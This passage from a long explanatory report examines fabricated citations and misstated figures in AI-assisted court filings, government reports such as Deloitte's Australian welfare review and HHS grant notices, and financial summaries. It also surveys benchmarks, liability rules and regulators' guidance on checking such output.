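Lawyers in US federal courts have a similar duty under Rule 11, a general rule about court filings that long predates language models. Under the American Bar Association's guidance, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, with no number specified, and senior lawyers must set clear policies.

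Penalties vary enormously:

| Case | Consequence |
|---|---|
| *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, 2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served; the lawyer had falsely blamed an intern |
| *Ayinde* (England, 2025) | £2,000 each from the barrister and the law centre, and referrals to regulators |
| *Bandla* (England, 2025) | Loss of the grounds of appeal, after a former solicitor cited 25 non-existent cases |
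| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, 2025–26) | $110,204.38 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (US appeals court, 2026) | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (US appeals court, 2026) | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |

The Oregon figure is the largest in the database for a US case involving a lawyer. The median among the 158 such entries with a meaningful sum is $3,000. These sums can include the opponent's legal fees. About a fifth of the US lawyer entries record a professional sanction. In England, deliberate deception can lead to two years in prison for contempt and, in theory, life for perverting the course of justice.

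Admitting mistakes early seems to help. The judges in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that more openness would or might have led to a lighter penalty, and Judge Castel made a similar point in *Mata*.

A lawyer's mistake can also harm the client. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case from March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck out a husband's brief and dismissed his appeal because the brief contained false citations. There were 57 errors in 63 citations, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026). The lawyer denied using AI and has since been suspended.

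### Must lawyers say that they used AI?

Some courts require certificates about AI use in filings. Legal AI Governance, an unofficial guide to state rules, says that since December 2024 the federal trial court in Nebraska has required every brief to include a certificate that either no generative AI was used or a person has verified the text. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* considered a certification rule for its whole region and rejected it. The court that decided *Lnu* ordered two years of certificates, but only from the firm it had punished. Judges Neals and Wingate told the Senate that they had no rules on litigants' use of AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes interim guidance for the federal courts themselves, which only suggests that people consider whether to disclose AI use.

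A disclosure rule depends on people knowing that they used AI and admitting it. Someone who copied a case from an AI-generated search summary could sign a "no AI" certificate in good faith. A duty to verify every citation avoids this problem because it applies however the person found the citation. The Nebraska Supreme Court took that approach in *Prososki* and *Smith*, holding that a lawyer's obligations are the same with or without AI.

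### Do the rules reduce errors?

Judging by the lists of cases, the problem doesn't appear to be shrinking. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in the year of *Mata* to 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Nearly all of Lee's UK entries date from after February 2025, although English regulators had been publishing warnings since 2023. The High Court concluded in *Ayinde* that guidance alone was "insufficient".

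Rising case counts don't prove that penalties have failed. Many more people now use these tools, and errors might have risen even faster if courts had not penalized the early cases. The counts also don't show whether disclosure rules work, since a court that requires certificates may look harder for false citations and so find more of them.

A fair test would be to check every citation in random samples of filings from before and after a court adopted a rule, then compare the change with that in similar courts without the rule. The CPS did a small version of the first step after its extradition case. Legal Futures reports that managers reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found no similar problems. The review is reassuring about that lawyer, but the prosecutor in the boy's case relied on *R v J* in the same year.

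## What happens when unchecked text reaches government reports?

Government reports, unlike court filings, usually have no opponent who gains by finding their mistakes. Officials commission them, consultants or civil servants write them, and ministers may act on them before anyone else has read the footnotes. In most of the cases below, academics, journalists or lawyers found the errors after publication.

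The harm depends on what the false text was supporting. A report can cite a nonexistent book for a point that is correct and easy to support with real sources. In other cases, a false statement is part of the reason for a decision. Publishers tend to say their errors are harmless, which is sometimes true but needs checking.

### Deloitte's report on Australian welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system behind the penalties worked as intended. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cost A$440,000 (about US$290,000), according to Newsday (2025).

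The department had an early chance to check the references. Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI*, a set of papers disclosed under freedom-of-information law, show that an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" three days before the report was due. The list included 11 footnotes with broken links. Three led to a "page not found" error, and eight had a stray space in the address. The broken links were a poor guide to which references were false, because the invented books and articles had no links to test. The three missing pages belonged to real documents, judging by the same footnotes in the final report.

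Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, noticed the problems and alerted the media, as Fortune (2025) reports. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of the problems. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It had also cited a non-existent article by Carolyn Adams and given the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney. The journalist added that Carney's article argued against the kind of system Deloitte had cited it to support.

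Deloitte replied the same day that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list and "in no way impact or affect the substantive content". In a draft press statement, it said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources".

Five days later, the journalist alerted the department to an error in the body of the report. Deloitte had attributed a quotation to a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about the government's unlawful automated debt scheme, "Robodebt". The quotation, cited to paragraphs 25 and 26, put the burden on the decision-maker to be satisfied that a debt was owed. The court's order has no paragraph 25 or 26, and the words don't appear in it. Deloitte also misspelled the judge's name and, in three places, gave the case a reference number that belongs to an unrelated migration case.

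So the assurance of 22 August was wrong, because a made-up statement attributed to a judge about who must prove a debt is part of a report's substance, particularly when the report is about a system that can stop people's welfare payments.

The department then checked each reference. In a spreadsheet, it marked more than 30 entries in the final report for review. Some of the problems are trivial, such as a book dated 2024 instead of 2023. One entry swaps the first names of two accounting researchers. Another cites a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", but the department could find only a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes. A third cites nonexistent sections of a social security law.

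The department marked footnote 133 as accurate, but the footnote's web address ends with the department's own domain repeated several times, each time followed by "+2". Text like this can appear when someone copies a ChatGPT answer along with its source labels. The address led to a real page, so the footnote passed a check of whether the source existed.

### What Deloitte admitted about AI

The department learned about the role of AI indirectly. A second release, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, contains Deloitte's letters. On 2 September, Deloitte told a different department, Finance, in a letter that it had used generative AI for two "publishing-related" tasks: completing and formatting citations, and summarising a legal case "for formatting purposes". Deloitte accepted that the tools had likely contributed to the errors.

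Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, objected six days later that nobody at Deloitte had told her department this. The department had approved particular AI tools for a different job, analysing computer code. Deloitte also acknowledged that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

Completing citations and summarising judgments involve more than formatting. Completing a citation means supplying an author, title or page number missing from the draft, which a model may do from memory. Summarising a judgment is legal research. A manager who sees both tasks as formatting has little reason to send the results to a lawyer.

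Rishniw asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, about 22% of the price, because that payment depended on a report of professional quality. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. The revised report appeared on the department's website on the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, count more than a dozen deletions of non-existent references and footnotes.

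The new version also added a disclosure about AI. Deloitte's covering letter described this as a record of the code-analysis tools, which the department had approved from the start. The letter mentions no similar disclosure for the citations or the case summary, the two uses of AI that had probably caused the problems.

### Did the findings stand?

Deloitte told the department in September that the corrections didn't affect any finding or recommendation. This is believable for part of the review. Many footnotes cite interviews and internal documents rather than academic work, and citing a law book that doesn't exist doesn't make the analysis of computer code wrong.

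The legal and policy arguments are harder to defend, as the replacements that Deloitte proposed in August suggest:

| Reference in the July report | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| Crawford's non-existent book on the welfare agency Centrelink, cited six times | One chapter by Crawford and two co-authors, with no page numbers |
| Crawford's non-existent book on administrative discretion | A collection on executive power that she co-edited |
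| Adams's non-existent article on responsibility in social security | Her article on the structure of the information commissioner's office, plus a 2008 article on regulation |
| Carney's article under a false title | His real article from the same journal issue |

The six citations of the Centrelink book had pointed to several page ranges between pages 45 and 125. A single chapter is unlikely to support every sentence that cited those pages. The article on the information commissioner is about a different public body.

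Deloitte responded that Carney objected to rigid, one-size-fits-all systems, whereas it was recommending a flexible system that would leave room for human assessment. The two positions may well be compatible, but that doesn't make the article evidence for Deloitte's recommendation, and readers of the July report would have taken the footnote as evidence.

Deloitte's staff may have reached sound conclusions from their own expertise and added references afterwards. If so, the conclusions might still be right, but the footnotes never showed how anyone had reached them. To test the claim that the findings still held, someone would have to remove each false reference, reread the sentence it supported and decide whether the remaining evidence was enough. Deloitte said that a review under its chief risk officer had examined the whole report, but its letter lists the changes without explaining how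 the reviewers tested each finding.

### Health plans and an AI policy

Deloitte's Canadian firm faced similar questions in November 2025 over a plan for health staffing in Newfoundland and Labrador, which had cost the province nearly C$1.6 million. *The Independent*, a local news site, found at least four citations to papers that don't exist, some of them credited to real researchers. Deloitte said it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations, but that AI hadn't written the report. It promised corrections and stood by its recommendations.

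Problems had already appeared in a White House report on children's health, *Make Our Children Healthy Again*, published in May 2025 under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited sources appeared not to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as lead author of one, said she hadn't written it. The first version had 522 footnotes, at least 21 of them with dead links, according to HealthDay (2026), which drew on the *Washington Post*. Some web addresses also contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations.

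The administration blamed formatting, corrected the report and said its substance was unchanged. It didn't confirm that anyone had used AI. Citing a paper that its supposed author never wrote is more serious than a formatting error, because the evidence cited doesn't exist.

In April 2026, South Africa's government withdrew its draft national policy on AI because at least 6 of its 67 references were fabricated. Looking up just ten references at random would probably have exposed the problem, since the chance of finding at least one fabricated reference was about 64% even if only six were fabricated.

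Organisations that specialise in technology have had the same problem. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published reports with faulty footnotes, and a company that sells AI-detection software said it found similar errors in a KPMG report on AI. The company had a commercial interest in finding such errors, which is a reason to check its findings. Checking whether a reference exists is easier than checking whether a passage "sounds like AI".

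### Grants for preventing teen pregnancy

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published new conditions for grants to prevent teen pregnancy, with footnotes that appear to cite nonexistent studies. A federal judge blocked the conditions in August. The footnotes played a small part in the ruling, though some accounts give the impression that they were the reason for it.

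Congress created the programme in 2009 and set aside $101 million for it in 2026. By law, about three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The rest pays for testing new approaches. The notices of 23 June required applicants in both groups to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS described as understanding how a healthy body functions. Three days later HHS cancelled 53 of the 67 existing grants, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026).

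Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education group sued. On 4 July, a legal assistant working for the plaintiffs' lawyers looked up all seven articles cited in the two notices. A sworn statement filed with Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes her method. She began with a web search, which found exact matches for only two. For the other five, she checked the contents list of the cited journal issue or the publisher's archive, then searched the authors' own publication lists and academic databases.

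| Study as HHS cited it | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues on factors contributing to unintended pregnancy | No such article found; the cited pages were 1–8, but the issue's print articles begin at page 388 |
| Klaus on abstinence and fertility awareness among at-risk youth | No such article found |
| Polis and Zabin on fertility knowledge and pregnancy risk | Similar title by the same authors in another journal |
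| Manhart and colleagues on sexual partners "Among Adolescents" | Similar title in another journal, about adults aged 18 to 39 |
| Sinai and colleagues on fertility-awareness methods | Not in the cited issue; a similar title appeared elsewhere |

A nearly correct reference can be worse than a typing error. The study behind the Manhart reference is about adults, but the altered title made it look like evidence about teenagers. Correcting only the journal name would not have fixed that.

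A failed search can't prove that a work doesn't exist, especially an obscure pamphlet from 2004. The statement also comes from one side in a lawsuit. But the search was careful, anyone could repeat it, and HHS didn't rebut it at this stage of the case.

### What the judge decided

Judge Christopher Cooper mentioned the references in one sentence of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 61-page *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), then quoted the lawyer's statement. He wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cite studies that appear either not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He didn't find that HHS had used AI, and his ruling didn't depend on whether it had.

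The legal ground was the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". An agency has to act reasonably and explain itself. It can fail that test by ignoring an important part of the problem, contradicting the evidence in front of it, or relying on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider. Cooper concluded that the new policy probably failed for several reasons.

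Some of the conditions were too vague to follow. For example, HHS said grantees couldn't "normalize" sexual activity among minors but never defined the term. Cooper also saw no evidence for requiring abstinence teaching everywhere, and noted that Congress had funded it separately with $35 million. He added that a programme to prevent teen pregnancy can hardly avoid talking about sex. HHS had also made large changes without acknowledging them, such as shortening grants from five years to two and apparently dropping its expert review of which programmes work.

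The false references appear in his discussion of body literacy, but HHS had a bigger problem there. It conceded in its own notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". The law requires most of the money to go to repeating proven approaches, which a grantee can't do if nobody has tested the approach. HHS also gave no reason for making every experimental project adopt body literacy.

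The ruling would therefore almost certainly have been the same without the sentence about AI. Seven perfect citations wouldn't have saved the policy either, because they wouldn't have defined the vague terms or explained the changes. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) argues that the false references appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none existed. This describes the body-literacy requirement well, but it doesn't show that anyone invented the studies deliberately. A model asked to find support for an idea with hardly any research behind it could produce the same list.

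At the hearing, the government's lawyer tried to soften the policy by saying that not all teaching had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper refused to consider this because a court reviews the reasons an agency gave when it made its decision, not reasons its lawyers supply later. Deloitte's client had no such rule, so Deloitte could offer new sources for sentences it had already written.

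### What the ruling blocked

Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stops HHS from applying the new policy, including through the June notices, until the court reaches a final decision. HHS can still offer grants under its earlier guidelines. It can also choose a new approach to teen pregnancy if the approach is lawful and HHS explains it.

The judge didn't restore the cancelled grants. He thought the cancellations were probably unlawful too, but he wasn't sure his court had the power to reverse them. The Court of Federal Claims handles many disputes over government contracts, and the law is unsettled on whether these grants count as contracts. If he ordered payment and turned out to be wrong, the government might never get the money back.

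He also declined to rule on the claim that the policy violated free speech, and stressed that his conclusions were tentative because he hadn't seen the full record. By 1 September, according to Crosscheck, HHS hadn't filed an appeal.

News coverage obscured some of these details. HealthDay reported that the ruling "may block funding cuts for now", although the 53 cancelled grants stayed cancelled. Crosscheck's article on false citations wrongly credits a sentence about the two types of grant to the appeals court in Washington, D.C. The sentence comes from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The quotation is otherwise accurate, and the error does not affect the article's argument.

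### The football match that never took place

False references are the easiest errors to count, but a false fact with no reference can do more damage. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police assessed the risk of disorder for authorities in Birmingham, England, who were deciding whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa. The police evidence included an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place. The local safety group barred the supporters.

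The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of Parliament that the force hadn't used AI and that the mistake came from a web search. In January 2026 he corrected this, writing that the mistake came from Microsoft's Copilot. He retired that month, after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him.

A reviewer looking for fake books and broken links would have missed the match because it looks like an ordinary fact. Comparing it with a list of West Ham's European fixtures would have exposed the error in about a minute, but only if someone had thought the claim worth checking.

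It's unclear how much the invented match mattered to the ban. The police had also described disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and inspectors later found that the force had exaggerated parts of that account and looked for evidence to fit a view it already held. Removing the invented match therefore wouldn't have settled whether to impose the ban. But an apology for "a citation error" would be inadequate, because the match was a factual claim about how these supporters had behaved before, given to people who were deciding whether to exclude them.

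### Testing the tools before using them

Some governments have tested AI summaries against the work of their own staff. In the best-known trial, in early 2024, Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, had the model Llama 2 summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into consulting firms. Staff summarised the same five, and assessors scored both sets without knowing that AI had written any of them. The staff summaries earned 81% of the available points and the model's earned 47%.

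The model was particularly poor at finding references to ASIC and putting them in context. The assessors thought its summaries could create extra work, because someone would have to go back to the submissions. This blind comparison with people covered only five documents and one old model, so it provides little evidence about current tools, but most of the error rates described earlier lack such a comparison.

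In 2025 the UK government tested its tool Consult on a narrower task, identifying common themes in consultation responses and sorting the responses under them. The test used more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The government reported that Consult found nearly the same themes as officials did.

That is encouraging for counting how many people raised a common concern. It is weaker evidence that the tool catches unusual responses, such as a nurse describing a danger that nobody else mentioned, because a tool can miss such a response and still agree with officials about almost everything else. The government also built the tool it was evaluating, so an outside test would be useful.

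### Rules for consultants and agencies

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that departments can add to their contracts to cover suppliers' use of AI. Such clauses help a client learn about AI use before the report arrives, rather than from a letter to another department. Like the courts' disclosure rules, they depend on people recognising and admitting that they used AI. Deloitte already had a disclosure policy, but its staff didn't follow it. The contract approved AI for one purpose, which may have made other uses easier to overlook.

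Disclosure also doesn't replace checking. If Deloitte had told the department in June that AI was completing its citations, somebody would still have had to look up Crawford's book. Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor quoted by CFO Dive, says firms should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. This is sensible, although AI is less able than an intern to explain where a quotation came from.

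The payment terms had more effect than the disclosure policy in the Deloitte case. Because the final instalment depended on quality, the department could ask for a specific sum without first proving how each error arose. But the department kept the report, and Deloitte kept more than three quarters of the fee. A contract could go further by requiring the supplier to provide a copy of every cited source, with the supporting passage marked. Like Judge Wingate's printing rule, this would make it much harder to cite works that don't exist. The marked passages would also reveal when a real source doesn't support the claim.

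US agencies must give reasons for their decisions whether or not anyone used AI, but courts enforce this duty only after someone sues. The plaintiffs got an answer about the references within two weeks of the notices appearing, and the court ruled about six weeks later. By then, Planned Parenthood's affiliate in Iowa and Nebraska had begun laying off the staff who ran its programme.

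## What can go wrong in finance?

Readers often put numbers from financial text straight into calculations. If a summary gives the wrong profit margin, an analyst may carry it into a forecast, then a valuation, then a recommendation to clients. Accounts also follow conventions that are easy to misread, such as stating the units only once, at the top of a table.

### Where firms use generated text

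Analysts use language models to summarize company filings and earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. Banks can use these models to draft credit memos, which set out the case for or against a loan. Generated text also goes into analyst notes, letters to clients and compliance reports.

FINRA, the non-profit body that oversees US brokerage firms, reported in December 2025 that its members most often used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. A year earlier, it had listed only three uses. In *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the law firm Debevoise counts a dozen additions to that list, including drafting reports and marketing material. FINRA's next annual report came out on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026), 25% of member firms now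 report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier.

British adoption figures are much higher, but they count any kind of AI, including older machine learning that writes no text. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) covers a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had put adoption at 75%. In 2024, foundation models, the broad class that includes language models, made up only 17% of the uses firms reported. So the 86% figure doesn't mean British firms are three times as likely as American ones to use generated summaries.

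The British survey is more useful on how firms supervise their tools. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of outside systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. The survey's respondents, about 100 firms, were describing themselves, so the true level of understanding could be lower.

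### How a correct number becomes a wrong statement

These examples are invented. In each, the summary takes its number from the source but misstates what the number means.

| Error | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | "Revenue: 48,300", in a table headed "£ thousands" | "Revenue was £48.3 billion" |
| Wrong period | Sales of £120 million in the second quarter and £235 million in the half-year | "Second-quarter sales were £235 million" |
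| Adjusted profit given as reported profit | A loss of £8 million, or a profit of £14 million before restructuring costs | "The company made a profit of £14 million" |
| Reversed sign | "Cash flow: (3.1)", where brackets mean a negative number | "The business generated £3.1 million in cash" |
| Lost condition | "If the sale completes, we expect debt to fall to £90 million" | "Debt will fall to £90 million" |

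The unit error is the largest, at a thousand times the true figure, but probably the easiest to notice. Anyone who knows that the company has 200 employees will doubt that it had sales of £48.3 billion. But a profit of £14 million looks normal. Companies often publish an adjusted profit that leaves out costs they consider unusual, and a reader who finds £14 million in the filing may not read its label.

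An arithmetic check can also miss figures from the wrong period. If a tool takes every figure from last year's report, sales minus costs will still equal profit, because those figures are consistent with each other.

In February 2023, Microsoft demonstrated its new Bing chatbot by having it summarise quarterly results from the clothing retailer Gap. The summary contained two errors of this kind. It gave Gap's gross margin as 37.4% after adjusting for a write-down, but Gap's release gave 37.4% as the unadjusted margin and 38.7% as the adjusted one. It also forecast double-digit sales growth, although Gap had warned that sales could fall in the following quarter. That model is obsolete, but people also confuse adjusted and unadjusted figures, so the first error is unlikely to disappear altogether.

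### A margin that rises "2%"

Suppose a company has sales of £500 million in two successive years, and its profit margin rises from 10% to 12%. Profit therefore rises from £50 million to £60 million. A summary calls the change in margin "a 2% rise".

The margin rose by two percentage points, which is the difference between the two percentages. As a proportion of its starting level, it rose by 20%:

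$$12\% - 10\% = 2 \text{ percentage points} \qquad\qquad \frac{12\% - 10\%}{10\%} = 20\%$$

A reader who knows last year's margin was 10% and takes "a 2% rise" literally will calculate a new margin of 10.2% and a profit of £51 million, which is £9 million too low. If the reader values the company at 15 times its annual profit, they will estimate its value at £765 million instead of £900 million, and a shareholder who trusts that estimate might sell their shares for too little.

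The phrase is hard to catch in review because a reviewer who looks up the margins will find 10% and 12%, subtract, and get 2. If the summary had said "from 10% to 12%", readers could have worked out the change themselves.

A research agent might do all of these calculations itself. According to Almazora, FINRA warns in its latest report that agents can compound hallucinated errors. In this example, the agent would misread one phrase and then multiply correctly twice, so someone who checked only the arithmetic behind the £765 million would find no error.

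### Tests on real filings

*Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) traces how researchers have tested models on financial documents. TAT-QA, from 2021, has more than 16,000 questions that require a model to combine tables with text. FinanceBench, from 2023, has more than 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A model has to find the right part of a long filing, read the table and often do a calculation. Results for GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, were mixed and varied with how much of the filing it received and how the software searched it. A newer set, SECQUE, has 565 expert-written questions on comparisons and trends, financial ratios, risk factors and the kind of insight an analyst might offer. A judge model grades the answers.

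*FAITH* (2025) is closer to summarization because it tests whether models misstate financial tables in their input. Its main result, as reported by *FinVerBench* (2026), is that the top models' accuracy fell from 95.6% on simple lookups to nearly zero on calculations with several variables. For example, a model might have to look up this year's operating profit, or calculate the change in operating profit per employee, which requires four figures and the right formula.

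Even 95.6% accuracy is low for a document with many figures. If each figure had an independent 4.4% chance of being wrong, a summary with 20 figures would contain at least one error about 59% of the time.

But misread figures can't explain the collapse on harder questions. A model that reads each figure correctly 95.6% of the time will read four figures all correctly about 84% of the time. A question would need about 67 figures for reading errors alone to push accuracy below 5%. So the models must have failed mainly at choosing the formula or doing the arithmetic, unless the figures in the harder questions were also much harder to find.

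Arithmetic errors and wrong inputs call for different remedies. Software can do the arithmetic in ordinary code, and models have become much better at mathematics since 2025, so a score near zero is probably a poor guide to current systems. But better arithmetic won't fix a calculation that uses the wrong figure, such as last year's number of employees.

Newer tests cover more of an analyst's job. *Fin-RATE* (2026) uses questions about SEC filings that span several documents, periods and companies. Comparing companies adds chances for error because they may end their financial years in different months or define "adjusted profit" differently. *FinVerBench* tests whether models can find mistakes in financial statements. *NumTrace* (2026) checks where financial agents get their numbers, which matters because an agent can give the right figure from memory or from the wrong document.

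High scores on old filings may overstate how well a model will handle new ones. *FinVerBench* cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, who altered the numbers in financial statements and found that models' predictions became no better than chance. This suggests that the models had been remembering the companies instead of reasoning from the accounts. Summarising is a different task from prediction, but a similar problem could arise, because a model may have seen a famous company's 2022 filing many times in training but can't have seen one published this morning. Buyers can get a fairer idea of how a tool will perform by testing it on new filings, or on old ones with altered figures.

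### Who is responsible for a false statement?

A financial firm remains responsible for its work when it uses a language model. FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, and the law firm Debevoise explains that using generative AI can trigger the rules on supervision, communications, record-keeping and fair dealing. Covington, another law firm, adds in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI* (2025) that AI output may count as correspondence or as a communication to retail or institutional investors. The financial firm must then review the output and keep a copy.

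In the United States, SEC Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also covers half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. For example, "The fund returned 4.2%" could be a half-truth if the figure is before fees and the difference matters to investors. But to get compensation under the rule, an investor generally has to prove that whoever made the statement intended to deceive or was reckless, so an honest mistake isn't enough.

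Similarly, under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act, a listed company is liable to investors for a misleading statement in its published reports only if a senior manager knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was.

These tests are hard to apply to generated text because the model has no intention that a court could examine, and the manager who published the summary may sincerely have believed it. A court might find it reckless to publish figures that nobody had compared with the accounts, depending on facts such as any warnings the manager had received. Clients who relied on personal advice may have other claims, such as negligence or breach of contract.

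The EU's main directive on investment services, MiFID II, requires information for clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

### What FINRA advises

FINRA defines a hallucination as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. Many summaries are instead tested for faithfulness to their source. Under FINRA's definition, a true founding date that the model added from memory would not be a hallucination, but "returned 4.2%" without "before fees" might count as misleading. A firm that tests a summariser only for false statements could therefore miss misleading ones that FINRA's definition covers.

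The guidance from December 2025 recommends testing tools for accuracy and reliability and then monitoring their output. Debevoise lists the details, including keeping logs of prompts and responses, recording which model version was used, and having people check regularly for errors. If a supplier updates its model in March and the new version starts confusing quarterly figures with half-year ones, the firm can use the version record to work out which notes to recheck.

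The newest report focuses more on agents. According to Almazora, FINRA suggests giving them narrow access to systems, keeping them out of those that handle trading, payments and account changes, logging their activity in detail, and making clear who can shut them down.

Restricting an agent's access limits the damage it can do on its own, but does little to make what it writes accurate. An agent with no access to the trading system can still wrongly report that a margin rose 2%, and a person who believes the claim can place a trade based on it.

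### Do bank rules on model risk apply?

Banks have procedures for checking models, but until recently "model" usually meant a statistical one, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The main US guidance dated from 2011. In April 2026, three regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

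The new guidance excludes generative AI in a footnote, on the grounds that the technology is new and changing quickly. If a language model writes a credit memo that reports a 2% chance of default, the guidance covers the statistical model that produced the estimate but not the language model. The language model could leave out the words "assuming the refinancing goes ahead" and make a carefully validated estimate misleading.

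Banks still have to manage the risk. The same footnote leaves each bank to decide, through its own risk management, what controls such tools need. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that general expectations about risk management still apply. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, but regulators can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI.

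Some of the old methods would transfer easily. "Effective challenge" means criticism from experts who are independent of the model's builders and have enough authority to get the model changed. It would be just as useful for a summariser. Other methods need adapting. A bank can test a default model by waiting to see how many borrowers default, but no later event reveals whether a summary was faithful. Someone has to compare the summary with its source, but the bank can do that on the first day.

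In autumn 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents. It calls these technologies "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term for all AI. The framework tells examiners that stronger controls may be appropriate where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting.

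The principle is sensible, but banks could easily misuse the example. A credit memo is an internal draft, and it may also be the only document that a loan committee reads before lending £20 million. By the OCC's own principle, that memo deserves strict checking even though no customer will ever see it. (The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a footnote says that a person reviewed, edited and approved the content.)

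State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that examiners had started asking about AI in routine inspections by June.

British regulators have chosen to build on their existing rules. regalert.today's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026) describes a letter to ministers from the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. The letter relies on principles for model risk that apply regardless of technology, so unlike the American guidance, they do not automatically exclude generative AI. A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that AI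 is a supervisory priority for the year. Whether a particular summariser counts as a model will still depend on the definition and on how the bank uses it.

### Has anyone lost money?

The error in the Gap summary is documented, but it occurred in a demonstration and isn't evidence that anyone lost money. The KPMG report with apparently false footnotes was about AI and didn't advise investors. The survey of executives covered by Accounting Today shows that AI errors get past reviewers, but it doesn't show what those errors cost.

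US authorities have brought cases over "AI washing", in which firms exaggerate their use of AI. Those cases concern false statements *about* AI, usually made by people, so they aren't enforcement against AI-generated summaries. FINRA's warnings and the bank regulators' frameworks describe what could go wrong.

It is therefore much easier to describe plausible harm than to identify an investor who lost money because a generated summary was wrong. The £135 million valuation error in the earlier example is plausible, since an analyst might take each step, but it's invented. Lijo's experiment, in which an AI reviewer let wrong figures into briefs on company results, is a little closer to real evidence, but nobody invested based on those briefs.

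One possible reason for the shortage of public cases is that financial firms have good controls. They employ people to check figures, and FINRA found that early uses of generative AI were mostly internal. The British finding that only 2% of firms give agents much autonomy also supports this explanation. But a firm that relies mainly on its supplier's assurances doesn't know much about its own error rate.

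Firms may also correct mistakes privately. A bank that finds a wrong margin in yesterday's note can send clients a new version without explaining how the error arose. Lawyers can't do this when their opponents find a false case in a public filing.

The third explanation is that nobody connects the error with AI. Unlike an invented book, a half-year figure labelled as a quarterly one looks like a mistake a tired analyst would make. Even if a client loses money, it may be impossible to show how much of the loss came from one wrong sentence, because share prices move for many reasons.

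Private correction and failure to trace errors probably explain more than good controls do, because both would keep cases out of public view even if errors were fairly common. But the evidence for all three explanations is indirect. A firm could learn much more by checking every figure in a random sample of the notes it sent to clients last year against the original filings. If it had kept the logs that FINRA recommends, it could also tell which wrong figures came from a model and which from its staff.

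## How does software check a summary against its source?

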